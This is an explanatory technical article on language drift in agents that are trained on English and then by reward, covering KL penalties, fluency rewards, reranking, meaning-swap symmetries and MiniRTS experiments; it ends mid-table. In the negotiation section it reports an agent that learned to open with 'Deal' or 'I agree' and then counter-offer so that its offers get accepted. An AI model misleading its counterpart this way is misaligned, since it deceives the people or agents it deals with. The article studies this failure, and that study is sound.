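# Why language-model likelihood penalties do not fix what words mean in trained agents

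## Agents that communicate in English and the penalties meant to keep it English

Language drift is the departure of an artificial agent's language from the human language it started with. It appears in agents that researchers train in two stages: they train a neural network on human text until it writes passable English, then train it to succeed at a task that requires exchanging messages with another agent. To keep the messages in English during the second stage, many researchers use a language model, a network that assigns a probability to any sequence of words, and penalize the agent for messages with a low probability under that model. The penalty encourages well-formed sentences but does not ensure that the words in them keep their original meanings. Most experiments on this question date from 2016 to 2023 and used networks far smaller than current language models.

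Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021), in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, trained a pair of agents to play MiniRTS, a strategy game in which each side gathers resources, builds an army of units such as spearmen and swordmen, and attacks the opponent's base. One agent, the instructor, reads the state of the game and issues a short order in English, and the other, the executor, carries it out. Both first learned to imitate human players from 76,045 orders and the actions that followed them. The researchers then trained the two agents jointly, with winning as the only reward, and the executor sometimes began to respond to "create spearman" by creating a swordman.

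The order is still good English because the instructor had to choose from the 500 orders that appeared most often in the human data. Its referent, the thing in the world that a word or message picks out, has changed. But a language model that scores only the words gives "create spearman" the same probability whichever soldier appears.

### The reference game and how agents learn in it

Much of the research uses reference games, which are simpler than strategy games. A speaker describes a target, and a listener must pick it out from other items. *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (Brandizzi, 2023), a review of the field, credits the philosopher David Lewis with introducing the game in 1969. In some variants the listener reconstructs the target instead of choosing it, or may ask the speaker for more information before choosing. The instructor and executor of MiniRTS are also a speaker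 and a listener, because one has something to convey, the other acts, and only the message connects them.

*Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) used a version with two pictures, a target and a distractor. Both agents get both pictures, but only the speaker is told which is the target. The speaker sends a sentence. The listener's network turns the sentence and each picture into vectors, and the listener picks the picture whose vector has the larger dot product with the sentence's vector. The speaker gets a reward of 1 if the choice is correct and −1 if it is wrong.

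The listener can learn from this by ordinary supervised training, because the researchers know which picture was right. For the speaker there is no such answer key: nobody has written down the sentence it should have sent. It learns by policy gradient, a form of reinforcement learning that works by trial and error. Write i for the thing the speaker has to convey, m for the message, and π(m|i) for the probability that the speaker sends m when faced with i. The speaker draws a message at random from π, the listener acts on it, and a reward R comes back. The training algorithm then changes the speaker's parameters θ in proportion to

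(R − b) · ∇θ log π(m|i),

where b is a baseline such as the average reward so far. A message that did better than the baseline becomes more probable, and a message that did worse becomes less so. Since log π(m|i) is a sum over the words of the message, the adjustment reaches every word in it, including words that had nothing to do with the success.

Nothing in this procedure mentions English. The quantity that training raises is the expected reward, which for a listener that takes action a with probability L(a|m) is

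J = Σ p(i) π(m|i) L(a|m) R(i, a),

summed over all things, messages and actions. The message appears in the speaker's probabilities and in the listener's, but the reward R depends only on what there was to convey and what the listener did about it. If a speaker starts to send "cat" for dogs and "dog" for cats, and the listener makes the same exchange, every term of the reward comes out as before. English meanings enter only through the place where training starts.

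Whether a speaker's words keep their meaning depends a good deal on the listener. A listener that learns jointly with the speaker can adapt to new usage. A fixed listener is trained on human language beforehand and then frozen, so a speaker that starts using "dog" for cats loses reward at once, provided the listener understood "dog" correctly to begin with. A human listener would be best, but reward training needs a very large number of rounds. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) note in *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* that researchers therefore usually replace the human with a simulator. They add that the simulator may itself change along with the agent, and that the two can then adapt to each other and move away from the language of the pretraining text.

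### Structural, semantic and pragmatic drift

Lazaridou and colleagues sorted such departures into three kinds, whose names are still used. Suppose the target is a picture of a dog running on a beach.

Structural drift, which Jacob and colleagues call "syntactic", is the loss of grammar and fluency. For example, the speaker sends "dog dog beach the the", and the listener still picks the right picture. Semantic drift is a change in what words refer to, and it can occur in flawless sentences. For example, the speaker sends "a cat is running on the beach", and the listener picks the dog because "cat" has become its word for dogs.

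Pragmatic drift requires a pair of pictures that are harder to tell apart. Suppose both show a dog running on a beach, but one is a little darker. The speaker sends "a dog is running on the beach" for the darker picture, and the listener has learned to pick that picture when it receives the sentence. The sentence is fluent and true of the darker picture, but it is equally true of the other, so a human listener can only guess. The speaker and listener use the sentence to mean the darker picture, though its words do not mention brightness.

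### The negotiation agents of 2017

An early and well-known case of drift came from *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), which built agents that divide a small pool of books, hats and balls by typing to each other in English. Each agent has private values for the items, which add up to 10 points over the whole pool, and its score is the value of what it gets. If the two report different deals at the end, both get nothing. The agents first learned to imitate 5,808 dialogues between people. This made them fluent, but they compromised too readily, so the researchers then trained them by policy gradient on the points they won. Facebook, where the team worked, described the reward for the final deal as passing back through every word the agent had produced.

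When the researchers updated both agents in this way, the agents' language diverged from human language. Dhruv Batra, one of the team, told Fast Company that "There was no reward to sticking to English language", and gave the example of an agent that repeats "the" five times to ask for five copies of an item. Infosecurity Magazine quoted the remark in *Facebook Pulls the Plug as Two AIs Invent Their Own Language*, a headline typical of the coverage, but there was no emergency shutdown. Mike Lewis, whom Snopes quotes, said that in some experiments the bots "weren't using English words as people do", and that the team stopped those runs and changed the method.

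The change had two parts. The partner became a fixed model that imitated humans, so only one agent learned from reward. That agent also received one supervised update on the human dialogues after every four reward updates. Researchers have since used these supervised updates as a remedy on their own. Lu and colleagues write this remedy as a single loss, the task loss plus α times the prediction error on the pretraining text. They compare it with a method in which a fresh copy of the agent trains for reward and the original then learns to imitate the copy's output.

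Even with both safeguards, the perplexity of human messages under the agent, a measure of how badly it predicts what people write, rose from 5.47 to 5.86 with reward training. Lewis and colleagues interpreted this cautiously, because an agent with a different bargaining strategy will also say different things, even if its words mean exactly what people mean by them. Perplexity does not distinguish a change in strategy from a change in meaning. They also noticed that their strongest agent, which combined reward training with a search over simulated continuations of the dialogue, tended to open a message with "Deal" or "I agree" and then make a counter-offer. They attributed this to the human dialogues, where such openings tend to come just before the end, when the partner rarely keeps haggling, so the agent had learned to use them to get its offers accepted. They classed this as a problem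 of coherence rather than drift, but the phrases are ordinary English and, as the agent uses them, no longer signal agreement.

### The KL penalty, the fluency reward and reranking

Three methods use a language model's score more directly. Two change the speaker's training objective, and the third, reranking, changes how the speaker chooses a message.

The KL penalty charges the speaker for moving away from a reference model, a frozen pretrained language model with probabilities p_LM. The speaker then trains to raise

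E[R] − β · KL(π ‖ p_LM), where KL(π ‖ p_LM) = Σ π(m|i) log( π(m|i) / p_LM(m) ).

The sum over all messages is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows large when the speaker often sends messages to which the reference model assigns almost no probability. The weight β sets how strongly the divergence is penalized. Lazaridou and colleagues, who credit the method to Serhii Havrylov and Ivan Titov (2017), used the divergence between the speaker's distributions before and after reward training. They added the penalty because reward gradients that run through the whole network can make it forget the English it had learned.

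The fluency reward is simpler. The speaker receives, for each message,

R + β log p_LM(m),

the task reward plus a weighted log-probability of the sentence. Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, used it in a translation game, where one agent turns French into English and another turns that English into German. The task reward was the log-probability that the German-writing agent gave to the correct German sentence, and the added term measured what the authors call the "Englishness" of the message in between. Without any such constraint, one of their models took to writing "punk" for "child".

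The two formulas are closer than they look. Multiplying out the logarithm in the KL penalty gives

−β · KL(π ‖ p_LM) = β · E[log p_LM(m)] + β · H(π),

where H(π) is the entropy of the speaker, a measure of how widely it spreads its choices. The KL penalty is therefore a fluency reward with a bonus for variety. The bonus matters for style, because a bare fluency reward favours the few most probable sentences in the language, while the KL penalty favours the same spread of sentences as the reference model. Lee and colleagues in fact added an entropy term of their own to encourage exploration, which brings their set-up nearer still to the KL version. In both formulas the language model receives the message and nothing else.

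Reranking leaves the sentence generator alone. In the version that Lazaridou and colleagues tested, a captioning model trained on human captions and then frozen proposes 20 sentences for the target picture, and the speaker's only decision is which of the 20 to send. Noisy-channel reranking scores each candidate by

p(t|m) × p_LM(m),

the probability that a listener who reads m will pick the target t, times the probability of m as a piece of language. This is Bayes' rule with the constant left out. Since the speaker cannot look inside the listener, it uses its own model of how the listener responds, and reward training adjusts that model. A second reranker, the product of experts, replaces p(t|m) with a learned score for how suitable the message is given both pictures, and raises the two factors to adjustable powers. Combining a listener with a fluency term was not new in 2020. Jacob Andreas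 and Dan Klein had done it for captions in 2016, and Brandizzi describes the parameter λ with which they traded one against the other.

### Likelihood with and without the thing described

It matters greatly which likelihood p_LM(m) stands for in the formulas above. The unconditional likelihood p(m) is the probability of a message on its own, which a model trained on text computes word by word, each word given the words before it. The conditional likelihood p(m|i) is the probability of the message given the thing it describes, such as the probability that a person looking at a picture would write a particular caption.

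In the example of the dog on the beach, with invented numbers, a text model might give "the dog is on the beach" a log-probability of −14 nats and "the cat is on the beach" −14.5. (Nats are the unit for natural logarithms; one nat is about 1.44 bits.) A captioning model that has the picture as input might give −9 and −18. The text model's difference of half a nat reflects only that dogs turn up on beaches more often than cats do. The captioning model's difference is 9 nats, a factor of about 8,000 in probability. With a fluency reward based on the text model and β = 0.1, a speaker that writes "cat" for the dog loses 0.05, while a right rather than a wrong guess by the listener changes the reward by 2.

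Bayes' rule gives the exact relation:

log p(m|i) − log p(m) = log p(i|m) − log p(i).

The right-hand side is how much the message raises the probability of the thing being described, and it is the only term that depends on what the message refers to. In the example, the sentence about the dog raises the log-probability of the picture by 5 nats, and the sentence about the cat lowers it by 3.5. The unconditional likelihood is the average of p(m|i) over everything people might be describing, and averaging removes only this term.

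A method can use either p(m), the probability of the message alone, or p(m|i), its probability given the target picture, under the same name. The rerankers of Lazaridou and colleagues take their language factor from the captioning model, which is conditional on the target picture, so a caption about a cat is at a disadvantage before the listener reads it if the target is a dog. With a plain text model instead, that disadvantage almost disappears, though the formula looks the same. Researchers have a practical reason to use the text model, because English text is plentiful, whereas a conditional model needs human descriptions paired with the things described, and these seldom exist for a new task. Even a perfect p(m|i) would not reject the sentence about the dog when both pictures show dogs, because the sentence is true of the target and p(m|i) does not depend on the listener's other options.

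## Why the training objective does not distinguish one assignment of word meanings from another

If a speaker and a listener trained with it both swap the meanings of "dog" and "cat", the task reward stays the same. When dogs and cats are equally likely targets, a KL penalty or fluency reward from a language model that reads only the text also stays the same, so the training objective does not favour English over the swapped version.

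### Relabelling the targets

Take a reference game with n equally likely targets, in which the agents earn 1 for a right guess and 0 for a wrong one. If t stands for the target and L(t|m) for the probability that the listener picks it on reading m, the objective with the KL penalty is

J = (1/n) Σ_t [ Σ_m π(m|t) L(t|m) − β · KL(π(·|t) ‖ p_LM) ].

Now renumber the targets by any permutation s, a rule that sends each target t to a target s(t) and never sends two targets to the same one. Let the speaker use for t the messages it used to send for s(t), and let the listener follow:

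π′(m|t) = π(m|s(t)) and L′(t|m) = L(s(t)|m).

In the new J, the bracket for target t is the old bracket for s(t). Every target still contributes one bracket with weight 1/n, so the sum has the same terms in a different order and J is unchanged. The same argument holds if the bracket includes a fluency reward, because that also depends only on the messages the speaker sends.

If the speaker sends a different message for each of n targets, permuting the messages gives n! conventions with the same score, including the English one. That is 2 conventions for two targets, 6 for three and 3,628,800 for ten.

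The proof reassigns whole messages to different targets without altering the messages, so it covers long sentences as well as single words. It does not cover exchanging two words inside sentences, since the neighbouring words may then no longer fit. It also requires the listener to change along with the speaker, so it does not apply when the listener is fixed.

*The Consensus Game* (Jacob, Shen and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two targets, correct and incorrect. A generator is told, with equal probability, to give a correct or an incorrect answer to a question, and picks an answer from a list. A discriminator sees only the answer and guesses which kind the generator was told to give. Suppose the question is where Barack Obama was born. If the generator sends "Nairobi" for correct and "Honolulu" for incorrect, and the discriminator reads them that way, the pair wins every round.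 These strategies form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can do better by changing strategy alone.

Relabelling also applies outside language. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) defines it for a wide class of cooperative problems in which several agents act and each observes only part of the situation. In that paper, a labelling is a set of one-to-one maps that renumber the players, states, actions and observations while preserving the problem's structure.

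Because conventions can tie, a population of agents can also shift from one to another without doing worse. *Dynamics in atomic signaling games* (2013) models a population whose players occasionally change their usage at random. The population spends nearly all its time in languages that let the players understand each other as well as possible, but it switches between such languages from time to time.

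This argument concerns how a convention scores, not how easily training reaches it. A network that already tells dogs from cats can probably swap the words "dog" and "cat" with a small adjustment, but it would have to memorize each photograph to learn an arbitrary permutation of thousands of them. Whether meanings swap can also depend on the starting point, as in a two-message game that Jacob and colleagues analysed in their work on MiniRTS.

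### What the KL penalty measures

The penalty splits into two parts, and the split shows what it does constrain. Let p(t) be the probability of each target, and pool the speaker's messages over all targets:

π̄(m) = Σ_t p(t) π(m|t).

Inside the logarithm of the KL penalty, multiply and divide by π̄(m). The average penalty, before the weight β, becomes

Σ_t p(t) KL(π(·|t) ‖ p_LM) = Σ_t Σ_m p(t) π(m|t) log( π(m|t) / π̄(m) ) + Σ_m π̄(m) log( π̄(m) / p_LM(m) )

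= I(T;M) + KL(π̄ ‖ p_LM).

The first part, I(T;M), is the mutual information between target and message, which measures how much a reader who knows the speaker's habits can learn about the target from the message. It is zero if the speaker sends the same mix of messages for every target, and log n if each message identifies one of n equally likely targets. The second part is the distance between the speaker's overall distribution of messages, across all targets, and the reference model's. A speaker that calls dogs "cat" and cats "dog" conveys the same amount of information as one that speaks English. If dogs and cats come up equally often, it also uses each word as often as the English speaker does, so both parts are the same for the two speakers.

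Galashov, Jayakumar and colleagues (2019) used this property deliberately in *Information asymmetry in KL-regularized RL*, which did not involve language. They trained simulated bodies and maze-running agents with a KL penalty toward a default policy, from which they withheld some information, such as the goal's location. The default policy could then learn only what is useful for any goal, such as how to walk. They showed that the penalty is at least as large as the mutual information between the agent's actions and the withheld information. The excess is the distance between the agent's average behaviour and the default, which is the second part of the formula above.

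A text-only reference model is a default policy without access to the target. The penalty therefore discourages the speaker from letting its words depend on the target, which the task requires. Singling out one of n targets reduces reward by β log n. At β = 0.1, this reduction is 0.07 for two targets and 0.92 for 10,000, while a perfect signal gains 0.5 and almost 1, respectively, over guessing. Raising β to preserve English meanings therefore makes the speaker convey less about the target, without making the words it still uses more likely to have their English meanings.

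### The best speaker under each device

The fluency reward, the KL penalty and noisy-channel reranking look like three different precautions, but the speakers they favour are closely related. Take the listener as given for a moment, and let r(m,t) be the expected reward for sending m when the target is t. Under the KL penalty the best speaker is

π*(m|t) = p_LM(m) · exp( r(m,t)/β ) / Z(t),

where Z(t) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve this equation for r(m,t) and put the result into the objective for target t. It becomes

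β log Z(t) − β · KL(π(·|t) ‖ π*(·|t)).

The speaker cannot affect the first term, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when π equals π*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives this proof and notes that it is mathematically the same as the one behind variational inference, a standard way to approximate a probability distribution.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and the trained model is the posterior. They discuss large language models trained on human preferences, where the reward depends only on the text. Without a penalty, the optimal model puts all its probability on the text with the highest reward, or splits it among texts that tie. The penalty prevents this collapse, which they say is why models trained with it stay fluent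 and varied. But in a reference game, a text-only prior assigns probabilities to the messages and not to what they refer to.

Korbak and colleagues also separate two ways training can go wrong. The target distribution may fail to capture what people want, or training may fail to approximate that distribution. Swapping the meanings of "dog" and "cat" is a failure of the first kind. A larger network or a better training algorithm would not help, because a perfectly trained pair of agents may use either convention.

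Now let the reward be the listener's log-probability of the target, log p(t|m), and set β = 1. The best speaker becomes

π*(m|t) ∝ p(t|m) × p_LM(m),

which is the noisy-channel rule. For other values of β the listener's factor is p(t|m) to the power 1/β, so at β = 0.1 it enters to the tenth power and the language model counts for much less. A reranker can approach the same distribution without training the sentence generator, by drawing many candidates from p_LM and choosing among them in proportion to p(t|m). (The noisy-channel reranker of Lazaridou and colleagues multiplies by the caption model's probability again after drawing the candidates from that model, so the prior counts more than once.) Korbak and colleagues make the general point that fine-tuning a model and filtering its samples are two ways to approximate one posterior. In this respect reranking offers no protection that the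 KL penalty lacks, although freezing the generator does prevent it from forgetting grammar.

The fluency reward leaves out the entropy term, so for each target its best speaker always sends the message with the highest value of r(m,t) + β log p_LM(m). Suppose the listener understands "dog" and "hound" equally well and the language model assigns "dog" thirty times the probability of "hound". The best speaker under the KL penalty still says "hound" about once in 31 messages, but under the fluency reward it never does. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) compared the two objectives for networks that write melodies and molecules. They noted that the optimal policy is deterministic without the entropy term, so they had to add randomness back when generating melodies.

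The translation agents of Lee and colleagues showed some of this narrowing, even though their training included a separate entropy term. Before reward training, the French-to-English agent used 4,657 different English tokens (words or pieces of words) on a development set, while the human translations used 5,303. Reward training alone raised the agent's count to 4,933, but adding the fluency reward lowered it to 3,819. The agent with the fluency reward also overused quotation marks, which are common in the text that language models learn from.

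Narrowing the vocabulary does not tie the remaining words to their old meanings. Averaged over the game, the fluency term is β Σ_m π̄(m) log p_LM(m), where π̄(m) is how often the speaker sends message m across all inputs. The term therefore does not depend on which inputs a message is used for. Lee and colleagues give the example of a speaker that has to convey two elephants and a lion. Under a language-model constraint alone, "democracy is a political system" would be an acceptable message.

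In each of these formulas, the target appears only in the listener's response. If the listener swaps the meanings of "dog" and "cat", r(m,t) and p(t|m) change accordingly, and the best speaker makes the same swap. The listener's response, which is the evidence in the Bayesian reading, is the only factor that could tie a word to its referent. When the listener is trained jointly with the speaker, that response also adapts to the speaker.

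Ueda and Taniguchi (2023), in *Lewis's Signaling Game as beta-VAE For Natural Word Lengths and Segments*, reached the same objective by treating the signaling game as a variational autoencoder. In a variational autoencoder, an encoder network turns each input into a code and a decoder network reconstructs the input from the code, while a KL penalty keeps the codes close to a prior distribution. Here the speaker is the encoder, the listener is the decoder, messages are the codes and a language model is the prior. Ueda and Taniguchi derive the noisy-channel form as the optimal speaker, and observe that the penalty is lowest when the prior equals the speaker's average message distribution. Their derivation covers games in which the listener reconstructs the target, and they leave games in which it chooses among several items for later work.

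Ueda and Taniguchi's experiments support the view that a prior shapes the form of messages. Agents with no explicit prior in effect have a uniform prior over all possible strings, which favours long messages because there are far more long strings than short ones. Ueda and Taniguchi instead gave the listener a language model that learned along with the agents and had never seen human language. They tested this setup on 4,096 artificial objects, with 16 runs per setting. An algorithm that looks for word boundaries found more segments per message when the objects had more attributes, as one would expect if segments behaved like words. It did not find this with either of the two simpler priors. The messages still failed one of the three criteria for meaningful segments. The speaker and listener determined what each segment meant, and different runs could settle on different meanings.

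### An example with two words

An example with invented numbers makes the size of the effects easier to judge. The target is a dog or a cat, and the speaker may send only "dog" or "cat". The reference model gives "dog" a probability of 0.6 and "cat" a probability of 0.4. The speaker always uses one word for dogs and the other for cats, and the listener always identifies the target correctly.

If dogs and cats are equally likely, the penalty for English usage is −½ log 0.6 − ½ log 0.4 = 0.714 nats. Of this, 0.693 is the mutual information. The remaining 0.020 (figures are rounded) arises because the speaker uses each word half the time, while the reference model assigns them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Exchanging the words swaps the two logarithms, so the penalty is still 0.714 nats.

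If dogs are instead the target in 60% of games and cats in 40%, English usage has a penalty of 0.673 nats. All of it is mutual information, because the words now occur as often as the reference model produces them. Exchanged usage has a penalty of 0.754 nats. The difference favors English usage, but at β = 0.1 it is worth only 0.008 of reward, the same as the loss from one extra wrong guess in about 120 games.

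In the third case, the reference model now receives the target as input, as a captioning model does, and gives the right word a probability of 0.95 and the wrong word 0.05. The penalty is then 0.051 nats if the agent uses "dog" and "cat" as English does and 2.996 nats if it swaps them, for any mix of dogs and cats.

| Targets and reference model | Cost of English usage (nats) | Cost of exchanged usage (nats) | Difference in reward at β = 0.1 |
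|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely targets, text only | 0.714 | 0.714 | 0 |
| Targets at 0.6 and 0.4, text only | 0.673 | 0.754 | 0.008 |
| Reference model sees the target | 0.051 | 2.996 | 0.29 |

The second case has a counterpart in research on agents that train separately and must understand each other when they first meet. *Exploring Zero-Shot Emergent Communication in Embodied Multi-Agent Populations* (2020) studies simulated bodies that signal by moving their joints. Movement uses energy and some intents are more common than others, so the efficient protocol uses low-energy movements for common intents and high-energy movements for rare ones. In principle, two agents could find this protocol independently. *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication* (2021) uses the same idea, with agents that all know how much energy each message takes and a Zipf distribution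 of intents, in which a few are very common and most are rare.

A language model's score can serve as such a penalty, since sending m reduces the reward by −β log p_LM(m). The penalty can be substantial when frequencies are very uneven. If the two targets and the two words have frequencies of 0.99 and 0.01 instead of 0.6 and 0.4, exchanging the words raises the average −log p_LM(m) by 4.5 nats, which lowers the reward by 0.45 at β = 0.1.

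But the penalty favours the protocol with the lowest average penalty, and this matches English only if things come up in the game about as often as people write about them. Suppose cats are the target in 60% of games and "dog" is still the more common word in text. The figures in the second row of the table then swap, and the penalty favours calling cats "dog". A researcher who builds a game with its own mix of targets has no particular reason to expect the frequencies to match.

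### When the reference model sees the target

A conditional reference model breaks the tie in favor of English usage. It compares the speaker's words for a target, such as dogs, with human words for the same target, so exchanging messages between targets changes the penalty. In the example, English usage scores 0.99 after the penalty, and usage with the messages exchanged scores 0.70.

This does not guarantee that agents who have exchanged the words will change back. Suppose the listener already takes "cat" to mean a dog, and the target is a dog. The speaker can send the human word h, which the listener will misunderstand, or the exchanged word x, which it will understand. If understanding adds Δr to the reward, x is the better choice whenever

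Δr > β · log( p_LM(h|t) / p_LM(x|t) ).

In the example the logarithm is 2.94, so at β = 0.1 the right-hand side is 0.29, well below the one point earned when the listener understands. The speaker therefore scores higher by using words as the listener interprets them, and the listener gains nothing by changing because it already interprets the speaker correctly. The exchanged convention scores lower than English but is still an equilibrium. The two sides are equal at β = 1/2.94, or 0.34, and the exchanged convention stops being an equilibrium only above that value. If a wrong guess loses a point instead of earning nothing, as in the game of Lazaridou and colleagues, Δr is 2 and the threshold rises to 0.68.

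By this condition, when β = 0.1 and Δr = 1, the penalty outweighs the reward only if the reference model assigns the human word more than about 22,000 times the probability of the exchanged one. A good captioning model may reach such ratios for an obvious error, but it is much less likely to for words with similar meanings, such as "jacket" and "coat".

Some messages do not differ in conditional likelihood. If "Mike has a hat" and "Mike is outside" are both true of two pictures, and people are as likely to write either caption for one picture as for the other, the logarithm is zero when the captions are swapped. The speaker can then use one caption for the first picture and the other for the second, or the reverse, without any extra penalty, which results in pragmatic drift. In a test by Lazaridou and colleagues, a joint listener picked the right picture on reading "Mike has a hat", although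 the sentence was true of both.

This remains possible because every penalty so far applies to the speaker, and the listener can interpret a sentence in a way no human would without being penalized. Jacob and colleagues therefore penalize both players in *The Consensus Game* for departing from a reference. The generator's reference is a language model prompted for a correct or an incorrect answer, and the discriminator's is the same model asked whether a given answer is correct. Each reference has the same information as its player, and the Nairobi convention is penalized on both sides.

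The method changes only the players' strategies and leaves the language model unchanged. On question-answering tests with LLaMA models of 7 and 13 billion parameters, it matched or outperformed the other ways of choosing an answer that the researchers tried. It could hardly have done so if the players had often swapped "correct" and "incorrect". The method's theoretical guarantee is weaker than this result suggests. It keeps each player's average strategy within roughly 1/λ nats of its starting point, where λ is the weight of the penalty. The researchers set λ to 0.1, which allows about 10 nats, and swapping two words in the example above takes only 3. The good results are therefore probably due partly to both players starting from the language model's own judgments.

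## Whether agents that start from English word meanings leave them

Swapped meanings may earn as much reward as English ones, but agents trained first on human language start out favoring the English ones. A pair that already uses "dog" and "cat" correctly would have to earn less reward before it could reach the swapped convention, so training that increases reward should not take it there. Work on large models gives this objection some support. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning and found that reinforcement learning tends toward the solutions with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model. If the model starts in English, the nearest solution should be in English too.

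Jacob and colleagues studied when agents abandon the word meanings they start with, first in a game small enough to solve exactly and then in MiniRTS. In the small game, the objection holds for only some starting points.

### A game with two messages

The instructor sees a triangle or a square, each half the time, and sends "push red" or "push blue". The executor sees only the message and pushes a red or a blue button. Both agents earn 1 if the executor pushes red for the triangle or blue for the square.

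Each agent has a single parameter. The instructor sends the message that is correct in English with probability θ_I, and the executor pushes the button that the message names with probability θ_E. If both parameters are 1, the pair speaks English. If both are 0, the instructor sends "push blue" for the triangle and the executor responds by pushing red, so the pair still wins every round. In general the probability of winning is

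J = θ_I θ_E + (1 − θ_I)(1 − θ_E).

The first product covers rounds in which both agents follow English, and the second covers rounds in which both reverse it.

Jacob and colleagues analysed the gradient flow of this game, which is gradient ascent with steps so small that the parameters change smoothly over time. Up to a constant factor that affects only the speed, the equations are

dθ_I/dt = θ_E − ½ and dθ_E/dt = θ_I − ½.

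Each agent therefore moves toward English when the other follows English more than half the time, and away from it when the other follows it less than half the time. Adding the two equations shows that θ_I + θ_E − 1 keeps its sign and grows in magnitude in proportion to e^t. Subtracting them shows that the difference between the agents shrinks in proportion to e^(−t). This gives the paper's Proposition 1, which states that the pair ends with the meanings swapped if the two parameters sum to less than 1 at the start.

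Take an executor that starts at 0.7 and an instructor that starts at 0.2. The executor's path is

θ_E(t) = ½ − 0.05 e^t + 0.25 e^(−t).

It falls to ½, which is chance, at about t = 0.8. By then the instructor has improved slightly, to 0.28, because the executor had until then rewarded English messages more often than not. Both then decline, reaching 0 by t = 2.4. The probability of winning rises throughout, from 0.38 to 0.5 and then to 1, so a researcher who watched only the reward would see steady progress.

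Of the initial success rate of 0.38, 0.14 comes from rounds in which both agents follow English and 0.24 from rounds in which both reverse it. This explains the outcome, because training strengthens whichever usage already succeeds more often, and for this pair that is the reversed usage.

The result is also consistent with the tendency that Shenfeld and colleagues describe. The KL divergence from the starting pair to the finished pair, averaged over the finished pair's behavior, is −log 0.14 = 1.97 nats if the pair ends in English and −log 0.24 = 1.43 nats if it ends swapped, so the swapped convention is nearer. Comparing the two distances for arbitrary starting values gives exactly the condition in Proposition 1, so in this game the pair always goes to the nearest convention, which is sometimes the wrong one.

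The objection holds when both agents start above ½, because their parameters then sum to more than 1. An executor that starts above ½ can lose the English meanings only if the instructor starts below ½, using the words backwards more often than not. That could easily happen if researchers pretrain only the executor, which Jacob and colleagues describe as the typical practice. If the executor starts at 0.7 and the instructor's parameter is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, 30% of pairs end up with the meanings swapped. If the executor starts at 0.95, 5% do.

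Real training is noisier than a gradient flow, in which the starting point determines the outcome. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, found that separate training runs from the same language model developed distinct usage.

### What a KL penalty changes in this game

Jacob and colleagues did not add a KL penalty to their signaling game, but their equations extend to one. Suppose the reference model does not see the shape and gives "push red" a probability of q and "push blue" 1 − q. Averaged over the two shapes, the instructor's penalty is

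θ_I log θ_I + (1 − θ_I) log(1 − θ_I) − ½ log( q(1 − q) ).

The reference model's probabilities appear only in the last term, which is a constant and has no effect on training. The executor's equation stays as it was, and the instructor's becomes

dθ_I/dt = θ_E − ½ − (β/2) log( θ_I / (1 − θ_I) ).

A fluency reward does even less here. Its average is β times a constant, so it leaves the original equations unchanged.

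Replacing each parameter x by 1 − x changes the sign of the left side of each equation and of every term on the right, including the logarithm. The equations still hold, so the mirror image of any solution is also a solution. If one starting point leads to English, its mirror image leads to the swapped convention in the same time, with the same reward and penalty at every moment.

The penalty changes which starting points lead the pair to English meanings. With the executor starting at 0.7, the pair ends in English if the instructor starts above 0.30 with no penalty, or above about 0.28 with β = 0.1. At β = 0.5, the pair ends in English even when the instructor starts at 0.2. The penalty pulls the instructor toward using both messages equally for both shapes. While its use of them is close to equal, the executor's reading of the words determines which meanings the pair settles on.

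That helps if the executor was trained well on human language. But the mirror image of this pair, with the executor at 0.3 and the instructor at 0.8, ends in English without a penalty, because the parameters sum to 1.1, and ends with the word meanings swapped at β = 0.5. The stronger penalty also makes the instructor less reliable. Once the executor has settled, the instructor follows the pair's convention only 88% of the time, whether that convention is English or its reverse.

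The review *Models of symbol emergence in communication* (2023) summarizes a related idea from the philosopher Brian Skyrms, that meaning emerges when a group settles on one of several possible signaling systems and so breaks the symmetry between them. In the two-message game, the starting point breaks the symmetry, and a text-only penalty favours neither system. Human examples that pair shapes with messages do favour one, because they push θ_I toward 1 wherever it starts. According to *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions* (2020), such paired data, in a method by Adam Lerer and Alexander Peysakhovich, enlarges the "basin of attraction" of the existing convention, which is the set of starting points from which training reaches it.

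### Wrong units in MiniRTS

Some common words changed meaning in MiniRTS, even though both agents learned from people before reward training. Based on the two-message game, we would expect that starting point to preserve the meanings of common words.

The human data came from Hu, Gong and colleagues (2019), in *Hierarchical Decision Making by Generating and Following Natural Language Instructions*. Pairs of people played 5,392 games against simple computer opponents, with one person writing orders and the other controlling the units. The second person's job was to carry out the orders, not to win, so what "create swordman" meant in these games did not depend on whether creating a swordman was a good idea.

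Reward training removed that separation. Jacob and colleagues gave both networks a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss or a draw. Unlike the executor in the two-message game, this executor sees the state of the game as well as the order, so it can learn which units win without relying on the instructor.

The instructor can only pick from a fixed list of human orders, so a language-model penalty could change only how often it picks each order. The penalty would not apply to the executor.

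Jacob and colleagues tested what the orders had come to mean by sampling orders to build a named unit and recording which unit the executor built. They put the results in a matrix of probabilities, with the named unit along one side and the unit built along the other. The off-diagonal entries, which are mismatches, would sum to 0 if the executor always built what the order named. The sum was 2.98 for an executor trained only on the original game and 1.98 for one trained on three versions of the game at once. If the matrix covers all seven unit types, the executors built the wrong unit about 43% and 28% of the time, averaged over types.

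Some of this may not be drift. Jacob and colleagues do not report this sum for the executor before reward training, and an executor that only imitates people also makes mistakes. The executor also receives several recent orders, so it may sometimes have been finishing an earlier one. The gap between 2.98 and 1.98 is better evidence than either number alone, because both executors had the same design and imitation training.

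Jacob and colleagues also paired the executors with instructors they had not trained with. An executor that has given words private meanings should do worse with a partner that uses those words normally. One new instructor had been trained only to imitate humans. The others had learned from reward in variants of the game (D, E and F) where the units have different strengths against each other.

| Instructor and game | Single-task executor | Single-task executor, three times the games | Multitask executor |
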